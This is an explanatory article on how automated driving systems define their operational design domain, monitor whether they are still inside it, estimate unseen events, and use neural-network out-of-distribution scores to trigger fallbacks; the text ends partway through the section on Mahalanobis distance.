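# How self-driving cars tell known road events from unknown ones, and when they fall back

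## What makes a road event known or unknown to a self-driving car?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while engaged. This includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. Developers specify, train and test the system for a limited set of situations, but the car can encounter others, such as a mattress sliding off a trailer or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The system then has to determine whether the car can continue driving normally or should do something more cautious.

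A car's judgement of whether an event is known matters more when no person is there to check it. The usual scale of driving automation runs from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), a standard on hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, reproduces the scale. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the level of driverless taxis, the system must handle problems itself, though it drives only in limited conditions. Nobody on board will correct a Level 4 car that treats an unknown event as a known one.

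### The driving system and its limits

An automated driving system (ADS) works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Perception software uses the recordings to identify lanes, signs and signals, and to list objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian" or "lorry". Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) summarises these stages as sense, understand, decide and act. An error in one stage affects the stages after it. If the perception software misses a cyclist, the prediction software can't estimate where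 the cyclist will go, and the planning software chooses a path as if the lane were empty.

Perception in particular relies on machine learning. A neural network learns to recognise pedestrians by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match a large set of labelled examples, instead of following written rules. Engineers then measure its accuracy on examples they kept back from training. That accuracy carries over to the road only if the data there are of the same kind. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, and it does not hold in traffic. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), learned components may react unpredictably to new events and behave inconsistently when inputs hardly differ.

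A developer usually supports the claim that a car is safe with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by documented evidence. The argument refers to a stated environment, and Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the guarantees still hold outside it.

### Three meanings of "known"

An engineer who calls a road event known may mean that it falls within the car's declared operating conditions, that it is represented in the training data, or that it was covered in testing.

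The declared conditions form the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, area, weather, speeds and times of day in which the ADS is designed to operate. In the definition ISO uses, "designed" means "specified", so an event is known in this sense if it happens under conditions that the developer has written down as acceptable. The conditions can also concern the car itself, including what its sensors can perceive. But an ODD does not list everything that might happen under those conditions. For example, if the ODD includes dry city streets at noon, a mattress lying on such a street does not take the car outside it.

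Training data sets a different boundary. A model learns from examples with a certain statistical pattern, called its training distribution. New inputs that fit this pattern are in-distribution, and inputs unlike it are out-of-distribution (OOD). The boundary is implicit in the examples rather than written in any document, and each learned model in the car has its own.

Whether a road event is known also depends on the scenarios developers used to test the system. ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes shaped by actions and events, and an event as an occurrence at a point in time, such as a tree falling on the street 50 m ahead. Some scenario catalogues are built by systematically combining conditions and behaviours. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), for instance, combines ODD parameters with a list of 21 driving behaviours to generate families of tests with pass/fail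 criteria. Regulators also want this kind of evidence. The first global regulation for automated driving systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, requires manufacturers to prove their designs through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, UN News (2026) reported. It takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

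"Tested" has a looser sense as well. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise how ISO 21448 treats scenarios that nobody has listed: developers look for them by exploring real roads and by running test fleets over long periods. The mileage has to stand in for everything missing from the catalogue, and a worked example in the standard gives an idea of how much mileage that takes. It concerns automatic emergency braking, which must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all vehicles cover in a year by the number of such collisions gives an average distance between collisions; call it D. The example assumes that unwanted braking follows a Poisson distribution, meaning that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the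 system braked without cause exactly once per D kilometres on average, the chance of covering x kilometres without a single case would be

e^(−x/D)

which falls to 5% when x is about 3D. With an invented D of 1 million km, the developer needs roughly 3 million km free of unwanted braking before claiming, with 95% confidence, that the system is no worse than the benchmark.

Fatal accidents are much rarer than rear-end collisions, so D is much larger, and Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the same derivation gives unfeasible distances for higher levels of automation. A test fleet also encounters events roughly in proportion to how often they happen, so it could meet its mileage target without encountering a single mattress on the road.

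### Inside the ODD and still unknown to the model

Hodge and colleagues draw the relation between the ODD and a learned model as a set of regions. The outermost region, W, is the world, meaning all the data the system could experience. The ODD, C, is a region inside W. Training produces a model of the ODD, M, which only approximates C and leaves part of it uncovered. M also contains regions, labelled B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or training.

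Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies in W but outside C, because the developer never committed to handling it. A rare European sign belongs to the ODD, but the model may fail to learn it if only a few training images show it, in which case the sign falls in the part of C outside M.

The patches in B have a different cause. Engineers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, but a model with an excellent overall score may still have failed to learn one particular sign. This failure is easy to miss because a detector that always misreads one of 100 equally common sign types, and reads the rest perfectly, is still 99% accurate.

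The developer can therefore vouch only for M without B. A check of the ODD establishes only that the car is in C. The car passes this check when it meets either the rare sign or the unlearned sign, because it is on an approved street, in good light and at a permitted speed. More images should help with the rare sign, but the developer may have to change the model or its training to handle the unlearned one. The developer can also shrink C. According to Hodge and colleagues, engineers narrow the ODD or refine the requirements when they find areas that the training data covers only weakly.

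Hodge and colleagues count B as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, along with the uncovered part of C. This stretches the term, because the unlearned sign may look exactly like images in the training set. A detector that measures only how far an input is from those images would not flag it.

ISO's example of an uncommon road sign does not fit neatly anywhere in the diagram. The developer left the sign out of the specification, so the system cannot process it properly. Yet the sign may well stand on a street inside the ODD, which the developer meant the car to handle without specifying everything that would involve. Hodge and colleagues call the difference between intended and specified functionality a semantic gap, and it makes unfamiliar data at run time more likely.

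At Level 5, C expands to equal W. The model must then handle the Chinese sign like any other, because nothing is outside the ODD. In practice, the edge of M is also much less sharp than a drawing suggests. An image consists of so many pixel values that no engineer can trace a border through all their possible combinations. Software in the car can only estimate how far an input lies from familiar data and apply a threshold.

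### How inputs move away from the training data

The diagram is static, but the data a car meets keeps changing. Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs x such as camera images, while p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct label for a given input, stays the same. The standard example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. A pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian, but the brightness and contrast have changed. The model learned to approximate p(y|x) where it had plenty of examples, and night-time inputs may fall where it had few, or cluster near the boundary between two classes, where a small error changes the answer.

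Hodge and colleagues list several causes of unknown events. Fog or rain can exceed what the designers anticipated, a camera can start to produce blurred images, and a worn mounting can make a sensor vibrate. Some data is too dangerous or too expensive to collect, which causes sampling bias. A car designed for US roads also meets different vehicles, weather and road layouts when it is sold in Britain.

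A semantic shift occurs when something appears that none of the model's classes covers, or when a class changes its meaning. A sofa on the road is a semantic shift for a model whose classes are limited to vehicles, people, signs and road surface. The review by Hodge and colleagues distinguishes label shift from concept shift. In a label shift, the set of labels changes, as it does with the sofa. In a concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same while the probability of a label given an input, p(y|x), changes. For example, if a city opens its bus lanes to all traffic, the lanes look the same but the label "closed to cars" is now wrong.

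A single event can involve both kinds of shift. If a car takes a tunnel because the bridge on its route is closed, the light changes, and the objects and rules it must handle may change too. A detector sensitive enough to catch subtle semantic shifts tends to be less robust to noise and ordinary changes in appearance.

### Dangerous or harmless, and known to whom

ISO 21448 treats whether an event is dangerous as a separate question from whether it is known. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when every part works as built but the system is not good enough for the situation. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, although no component has failed. The standard calls the system's weakness, in this case inaccurate perception, a functional insufficiency,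 and it calls the circumstance on the road that exposes the weakness a triggering condition.

The standard sorts scenarios within the ODD into four areas, which Patel and colleagues set out as follows:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

An ordinary left turn that the system handles well belongs to Area 1. Low sun behind a traffic light belongs to Area 2 if engineers know it blinds the camera but have not yet dealt with the problem. A fancy-dress parade behind barriers might belong to Area 4 because it is unfamiliar to the system but harmless. SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The search for hazards extends beyond the four areas, and Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard explicitly does not limit it to the ODD.

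Nobody can give a current example of an Area 3 scenario, because a scenario leaves Area 3 once it is found. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how this happens. Software generates unusual layouts and runs them in a simulator. When a layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the tool flags an Area 3 scenario. Safety engineers can then move it to Area 2 and, once they have a suitable remedy, to Area 1. Moving a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2 means only that the engineers now know about it, and the vehicle would still fail in the same way.

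In the four areas, "known" thus usually means known to the people who build the car. Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this is too narrow, and that unknowns should also be identified for the vehicle as a whole and for each learned model inside it. They ask whether something is within the knowledge of the engineer, vehicle or model, and whether that knowledge was enough to identify it on a given occasion. If a model detects a pedestrian in one video frame but misses them in the next, the pedestrian is an "unknown known", because the model can recognise pedestrians but failed to do so. Pedestrians wearing a type of clothing that was absent from the training data may be "unknown unknowns" for the model.

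The same event can be known to a model, the vehicle or the engineers but unknown to the others. A model that reads traffic signs cannot recognize pedestrians, but this does no harm if another model in the same car detects them. A car can also fail to act on information it has. If the cameras miss a pedestrian and the lidar detects her, but the software gives the cameras priority, the planner does not act on the lidar's detection. Madala and Do also imagine a collision caused by a pedestrian's reflective costume. Engineers who had never seen such a costume could not have designed for it.

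An event unknown to the engineers is not always unknown to the car, because a learned model may generalise and respond correctly to something its makers never considered. The developer cannot claim this ability in advance, though, because nobody specified or tested the case. Madala and Do argue conceptually, with one running example and no experiment, so they do not show how often the engineers' and the car's perspectives differ. The possible difference still matters for a driverless car, because an engineer's catalogue helps the car only if its entries have changed the software. On the road, the car has to rely on what its own sensors and models can establish.

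The most useful category for deciding when to fall back is the "known unknown". Madala and Do illustrate it with a runtime monitor, a component that watches the driving system in operation and, in this case, detects that a model is uncertain about its input. The car still cannot identify what is in the road, but it can respond to the detected uncertainty with a fallback, which is any behaviour that replaces normal driving when the system is no longer reliable. Fallbacks can go as far as a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it should not continue its trip.

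### Four events under the three meanings

An invented driverless taxi that serves one European city will serve as the example. Its ODD specifies speeds of up to 60 km/h, visibility of at least 100 m and the country's traffic signs. Its developer trained its models on recordings made in the same city. Its test catalogue includes a van that crosses two lanes and cuts in just ahead of the taxi, which the recordings rarely show. The labels below apply only to this taxi, since another developer might, for example, have collected images of mattresses and tested for them.

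| Event | Inside the declared ODD? | Inside the training distribution? | Among the tested scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress in the lane, in clear weather | Yes: road, speed and visibility are all within limits | No: none of the model's classes covers it (semantic shift) | No |
| Fog that cuts visibility to 40 m | No | No: the recordings contain only thinner fog (covariate shift) | No, except for tests of whether the car detects the limit |
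| Foreign traffic sign left behind by a film crew | No: the ODD specifies domestic signs only | No | No |
| Van cutting in across two lanes | Yes | Barely: the recordings contain a handful of cases | Yes, in simulation and on a test track |

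## How is the set of known situations drawn up, and how does the car check that it is still inside it?

### Writing the ODD as a list of limits

The invented taxi has an ODD with limits on speed, visibility and traffic signs. A full ODD covers many more attributes, which are properties of the surroundings that can vary, such as road type, rainfall or the presence of pedestrians. Two standards, PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and ISO 34503 (2023), provide ready-made lists of attributes, which both call an ODD taxonomy. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects to the name because the lists describe the whole world in which vehicles drive, whereas an ODD belongs to one particular vehicle and changes whenever the developer changes the sensors or the design.

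Shakeri writes an ODD as a set of statements, each of which compares one attribute with a permitted value. In the example, a system may drive only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h:

(road type = motorway) AND (pedestrian present = false) AND (speed < 60 km/h)

The car is inside its ODD when every statement is true. Writing the limits this way exposes ambiguities that are easy to miss in a sentence. For instance, "up to 60 km/h" seems to include 60, but the formula excludes it, so engineers have to choose which they mean.

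Only the developer can draw up the full list of conditions a car is designed to drive in, called its operational design domain (ODD). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium argues in its guidance on describing ODDs that outside testers cannot work out a vehicle's complete ODD. Manufacturers therefore have to describe it in enough detail for customers, regulators and road operators.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US states, files its ODD with the authorities in California. The version in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), addressed to the state's Public Utilities Commission, is the one that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025:

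| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Road type | All roads and areas that ride-hailing and goods delivery can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the roadway |
| Time of day | All times of day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

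Apart from the map, the only firm exclusion is snow and ice. Waymo gives no figure for "widespread" in this statement, so engineers must choose a measurable proxy before software can check for it.

Waymo can also impose tighter limits on some or all of its cars, for example at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather. It designs the ADS to be able to reach a minimal risk condition when a car meets conditions outside its current limits. A car can therefore be outside its current limits while still inside the ODD that the state approved.

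### Checking the limits on the road

Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as testing whether the conditions the car's sensors currently measure satisfy the ODD specification. The monitor first needs a value for each attribute. Satellite positioning and a stored map give the car's location and the type of road. A rain sensor measures rainfall, and software can estimate visibility from the distance at which the cameras and lidar still detect objects. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, also include the ADS's behaviour, such as its speed, and the vehicle's state, such as its tyre pressure.

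The monitor then compares each value with its limit. For road type this is a simple lookup, but measurements of rain or visibility contain errors. Suppose the taxi needs at least 100 m of visibility, and the errors in its estimate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 m. If the true visibility is just under 100 m, the estimate will be above 100 m almost half the time. Engineers can instead require an estimate of at least 116 m, which would occur only about 5% of the time if the true visibility were 100 m. With this margin, however, the taxi will sometimes fall back in fog that it could have handled. Shakeri notes that methods for measuring such attributes remain largely unstandardised.

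A car that notices an exit only after crossing the limit has to fall back in conditions for which nobody built it, so the monitor should also look ahead. Ríos Insua and colleagues do this with a forecast. In a simple version of their model, F_t is the true value of an attribute at time t and G_t is the measured value:

G_t = F_t + V_t

F_t = F_(t−1) + W_t

V_t is sensor noise, and W_t is the random change in the conditions from one time step to the next. The model uses these to produce a probability distribution for the measurement k steps ahead. In the researchers' example, ten steps of half a second each give a forecast that covers the next 5 seconds. The monitor calculates how much of the probability lies outside the ODD. It issues a standard warning if that amount exceeds a lower threshold and a critical warning if it exceeds a higher one.

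In an invented example, the taxi estimates the current visibility at 130 m. The standard deviation is 10 m for this estimate, 10 m for the sensor noise and 5 m for the random change per step. These errors are independent, so their variances add up, and the forecast for ten steps ahead has a variance of 10² + 10 × 5² + 10² = 450, or a standard deviation of about 21 m. The chance of a reading below 100 m is about 8%, and it rises to 24% if the estimate drops to 115 m. With thresholds of 5% and 20%, the taxi issues a standard warning at 130 m and a critical one at 115 m.

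This simple model treats better and worse visibility as equally likely, so it reacts late when a car drives steadily into a fog bank. Engineers can correct for this by adding a trend. The forecast also helps detect sudden changes. If a measurement is one to which the model gave very little probability, the monitor can issue an alert before any value crosses a limit. Ríos Insua and colleagues designed their warnings for cars with a driver who can take over, and tested them in a simulated case study. In a driverless taxi, a critical warning has to trigger a fallback instead.

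Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, point out that a complete safety case has to ensure that the automated driving system will not leave its operational design domain. The route planner can do much of this for location and road type by choosing only permitted roads. But the weather can change during any trip, so the car has to keep measuring it.

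### Narrowing the limits when a component degrades

An ODD describes what the car can handle when all its parts work. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, proposed shrinking the ODD during the drive if a component degrades. They call the smaller set of conditions a restricted operational domain. The car can keep driving within it, whereas a simpler design would make the car stop at every serious fault.

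*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes how the parts of this design work together. Health monitors check the components and pass their results to a software manager, which works out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the car is operating within them, and a supervisor selects the operating mode, which can be an emergency manoeuvre. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes a proof-of-concept implementation.

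According to Nolte and colleagues, the 2018 design left open how the planning software should use the monitoring results. They want the planner to consider only actions that both the traffic and the car's remaining capabilities allow. A car that has lost rear sensor coverage, for example, could stay in its lane but would avoid changing lanes. These decisions can take seconds, so the researchers think a car may also need a separate fallback layer that reacts much faster to critical errors.

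Mut, Sauter and colleagues, in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, apply the same principle to a car with weakened brakes, which could lower its maximum speed or keep a larger distance from other vehicles. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the brakes deliver only half their usual deceleration, a car travelling at 60 km/h has to slow to about 42 km/h to keep the same braking distance. If the car cannot find a reduced ODD that fits its condition, it may still have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition.

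Developers can also divide the ODD before the car drives. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) summarises a proposal by the safety researcher Philip Koopman and colleagues to split it into micro-ODDs, each with its own driving behaviour, such as slower, more careful driving. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), ODD monitoring can detect when the car is nearing the ODD's limits and reduce the car's functions before its normal performance becomes unsafe.

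### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development, before they have much data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, do the reverse and calculate it from recordings. They treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Around every point they place a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, α_i(x) is the value of the i-th kernel, and the combined value is

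α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

For example, two recordings that each contribute 0.6 give a combined value α(x) of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The new condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using held-back recordings, so that the method wrongly excludes only a chosen share of ordinary conditions, such as 10%. If they also have examples from outside the ODD, they shrink the kernels that contribute most at those points until α(x) is low enough there.

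They tested the method on artificial ODDs whose true boundaries they knew, including a ring and a banana shape, and on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but not on road driving. The aircraft data contained 622,110 recorded states for vertical avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal avoidance. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. However, with the threshold set to wrongly exclude 10% of new conditions that resemble the recordings, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The test conditions came from a wider range than the recordings, including large parts of the ODD that the recordings did not cover.

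A cruder approach is to draw the tightest boundary without dents around all the recordings, like a rubber band around pins. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical data, this boundary wrongly accepted 55% of the test points there. The kernel method accepted 4%, or 0.6% once it had examples from the excluded region. But on the artificial two-dimensional ODDs, the kernel method ranked conditions no better than the strongest existing statistical methods. Its main advantage is that the same data always produce the same boundary, regardless of the order they arrive in, which makes the result easier to certify.

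Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a boundary shows where recordings are dense, which may differ from where the system is safe. If a fleet often drove in heavy rain and handled it badly, heavy rain would still fall inside the derived ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, also describes the gap between declared limits and a model's data, which the rare European sign illustrated. A check on named parameters therefore complements detectors that use a neural network's response to an input.

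### Why a list of attributes stays incomplete

Ten attributes with five possible values each produce nearly 10 million combinations, and twenty produce about 95 trillion. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking, which are ordinary on their own but difficult together. A monitor that checks attributes one by one won't flag this combination if each value is within its limit. Engineers can write joint limits, such as a lower top speed in rain, but Christensen and colleagues consider many of these relationships almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather.

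Some attributes also go unmeasured. Shakeri gives the example of a car without a smoke detector. If the ODD also omits smoke, engineers have to decide what the omission means. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, the system may operate at any value of an attribute that the ODD omits, so the car would count as inside its ODD in smoke of any density. The opposite rule, which would forbid anything the ODD omits, would be unworkable because every street contains something that nobody listed.

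Other attributes are missing because they did not exist, or nobody had thought of them, when engineers drew up the list. Rahmani and colleagues cite e-scooters, which were once new to traffic but soon stopped being rare. Nolte and colleagues describe an ODD as an attempt to turn an open world, where almost anything can happen, into a closed one under stated assumptions. A smaller ODD reduces the risk that these assumptions are wrong but cannot remove it. Developers use machine learning because a full specification is hard to write.

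### Estimating what is missing

Engineers cannot list the events they have never seen, but they can estimate how often such events will occur. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and based on an idea of Alan Turing's, needs only a log of events sorted into kinds. If the log contains N events, and n₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

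Suppose a test fleet has logged 10,000 events, and 120 kinds of event occurred only once. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%. Over the next 1,000 events, the fleet should meet roughly 12 new kinds.

This works because the next real event is much like an event removed at random from the log and compared with the rest. Of the 10,000 logged events, 120 are the only ones of their kind, so each would have surprised engineers who had seen only the rest of the log. The chance that the next event will be of a kind not in the log is therefore also about 120 in 10,000.

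The result depends on how engineers define a kind. If they count mattresses, sofas and ladders separately instead of grouping them as "object in lane", more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will be higher. The formula also assumes that future events come from the same source as the logged ones, so an estimate from one city is of little use for another. Waymo completes a validation process before it starts driverless operation in a new area. Events that no monitor or engineer detected are missing from the log. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

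Koopman's heavy-tail argument concerns how fast the surprises run out. Here, a distribution has a heavy tail if very many kinds of event are each extremely rare but together account for a substantial share of events. Suppose that on each of two invented road networks, a car meets an event its developer has not prepared for once per 100,000 km on average. The first network has 10 kinds of such events, each occurring once per million km, while the second, heavy-tailed network has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion km.

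A test fleet now drives 5 million km on each network and meets about 50 surprises on each, and engineers fix every problem it encounters. On the first network, these surprises include almost all the kinds, so the repairs raise the average distance between surprises to about 15 million km. On the second, nearly every surprise is of a different kind and thousands of kinds remain, so the average distance after the repairs is still only about 100,500 km. The developer could recognize this from the Good–Turing estimate, because nearly all the kinds in the second log occur only once.

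This argument matters more as a fleet grows. Koopman, whose definition Rahmani and colleagues quote, describes an edge case as a rare situation that still occurs often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week in January 2026. At that rate, something that happens once in a million trips happens about every two weeks. A fleet ten times as large would encounter it ten times as often, even if each car were just as safe as before. A larger fleet also encounters new kinds of situations sooner, but this only helps if engineers can deal with them as fast as they arrive. Koopman's argument does not establish how heavy the tail is on any real road network, so a developer has to find that out from its own logs.

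### Turning a flagged event into a known one

If a monitor raises a flag when the taxi encounters the mattress, the car should save the raw sensor recordings from before and after, because its list of detected objects may leave out the mattress. Detection in the running car, which Rahmani and colleagues call online detection, reduces the amount of data to collect by focusing on unusual scenes. Offline detection, which searches stored recordings, is slower but more thorough. Developers need both, since a car that passes a mattress without raising a flag may not save the recording.

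Engineers then sort the flags, a step known as triage. Some flags come from a dirty lens, and others repeat an event already in the log. Rahmani and colleagues point out that an unusual object far from the drivable area may be an anomaly without making driving harder. A mattress in the lane therefore takes priority over one in a front garden.

Next, people label the recordings by marking the mattress and assigning it a class. If no existing class fits, engineers have to add one, such as "debris". They should also mark similar objects that labellers left unmarked in older recordings, or the model will learn from contradictory examples.

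A few new recordings among millions may have little effect on a model, so before retraining it, engineers can search the archive for similar objects or create more examples in simulation. They can also solve the problem without retraining, for instance by changing a planning rule or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD).

Engineers then have to revalidate the new software. Because retraining can make a model worse at tasks it used to perform well, they have to repeat the existing tests and add new ones with mattresses. The new tests should vary the light, the position of the mattress and the speed of the taxi, and should not reuse recordings from training. If the software passes, mattresses are both represented in the training data and covered in testing. The ODD does not change, because it already included the street.

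This takes time, and other cars in the fleet may encounter a mattress before they receive the new software. Temporary operating limits can help with hazards tied to a place, a time of day or the weather, but they are less useful for mattresses, which can turn up on any street.

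## How can a neural network's response show that an input is unfamiliar?

When the taxi encounters the mattress, the ODD monitor does not flag it, because every attribute on its list is within limits. Other software in the car can compare a neural network's response to the new camera image with its responses to ordinary training images. With this method, an input is known if it fits the training distribution.

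A classifier is a network that sorts images into classes. Its early layers turn the image into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the feature vector, and images with similar content tend to have similar vectors. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, which is higher when the features indicate that class more strongly. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. A detector can use the probabilities, the logits, the features or the image itself to calculate an OOD score, which measures how unfamiliar the input is.

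### Why a classifier can be confident about something new

For N classes with logits z_1 to z_N, softmax gives class j the probability

p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_N))

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so it has to divide that total among the classes it has. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with four classes: pedestrians, cars, lorries and cyclists. If a deer steps onto the road, the network would ideally assign 25% to each class, but it may instead classify the deer as a car with high confidence, meaning a probability close to 1.

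Training does little to prevent this. It adjusts the network to give labelled examples a high probability for the correct class, but leaves its response to other inputs open. If the deer triggers some of the features that separated cars from pedestrians in the training images, the logit for "car" goes up.

Each logit is essentially a weighted sum of the features, so doubling all the features doubles the gap between the logits. The exponential function then exaggerates this gap. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives a top probability of 95%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. An image that produces extreme feature values can therefore get a higher confidence than any image in the training set.

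### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score uses the confidence anyway. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline for later methods:

score = 1 − (highest p_j)

This is the maximum softmax probability method. It works to some extent because unfamiliar images get lower top probabilities on average, though some, like the deer, get very high ones.

Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between the logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs the logits (8, 1, 0) for one image and (3, −4, −5) for another. The second image's logits are each 5 lower, so softmax gives both images the same probabilities, the highest being 0.999. But the lower logits suggest that the second image matched none of the classes well.

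The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps this information. It uses the bottom half of the softmax formula:

E = −log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_N))

The first image has an energy of −8.0 and the second has −3.0. Higher energy means a less familiar image, so a threshold of −5 would flag only the second.

The energy score's weakness comes from how developers normally train classifiers. Adding the same constant to every logit of an image changes neither the probabilities nor the training error, so ordinary training doesn't force the overall level of the logits to reflect familiarity. It often does, but an unfamiliar object such as a deer also has low energy if it produces a large logit for "car". Liu and colleagues also described extra training that pushes the energies of known images and sample unknown images apart.

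Shiyu Liang and colleagues published another early method, ODIN, in 2017. It divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax, which makes extreme probabilities more moderate. It also changes the pixels slightly to raise the top probability, which tends to rise more for known images. The division alone could not separate the two images above, since the gaps between logits would still be the same in both.

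Newer scores do not always beat the baseline, which is the maximum softmax probability. Hodge and colleagues describe a study in which Averly and Chao compared it with the highest logit, the energy score and a score based on gradients. No score was best on every dataset and network, but the maximum softmax probability did best overall.

### From a score to an "unknown" label

To turn the network's response into a decision, engineers choose a threshold beyond which the software labels an input unknown. They set it using recordings held back from training. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training images would flag too many ordinary images later.

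Suppose the taxi's developer holds back 10,000 images from ordinary drives and accepts false flags on 5% of them. Engineers calculate each image's OOD score and set the threshold at the value that 500 of the scores exceed. The images should come from separate drives, because two frames from the same second are almost identical.

Engineers can set the detector's threshold using only known images, but that fixes only the share of known images it wrongly flags. To find out how many unknown inputs it catches, they have to test it on some, and the result may not hold for other kinds of unknown input.

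Researchers usually summarise such tests with two measures. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of unknown inputs caught against the share of known inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher OOD score than a random known one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

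In an invented test, four known images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three unknown images score 4, 5 and 7. The unknown image scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of one known and one unknown image, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. With only three unknown images, catching 95% means catching all of them. The threshold must then lie just below 4, which wrongly flags one of the four known images, the one that scored 6, so FPR95 is 25%.

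A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be a nuisance in use. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". They then showed the networks three kinds of unknown input. For one network, DenseNet-121, the maximum softmax probability gave these results:

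| Unknown input | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from other collections of classes | 0.87 | 57% |
| House numbers photographed from the street | 0.95 | 13% |
| Random noise | 0.99 | 3% |

The detector thus falsely flagged more than half of the ordinary images despite an AUROC of 0.87. On another network, VGG16, the same scoring method rated random noise as more familiar than real test images in about two thirds of pairs, for an AUROC of 0.33. ODIN's AUROC on that network was even lower, at 0.06. A detector that works on one network can therefore fail on another, even when both learned from the same images. Henriksson and colleagues also found that detection generally improved as the networks became more accurate. These were not road images, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how well the detectors would work in a car.

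Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write the requirement for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector as a pair of numbers, such as a maximum share of false flags when the detector catches a given share of unknown inputs. Engineers can't test a requirement that only asks for "a robust OOD detector."

### Distance from the training data

A detector can also use the network's feature vector, which holds more information than a few class probabilities. The features of training images form one or more clusters for each class, so a new image whose features lie far from every cluster is probably unfamiliar.

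The Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues used for this purpose in 2018, takes account of how spread out each cluster is:

d = √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

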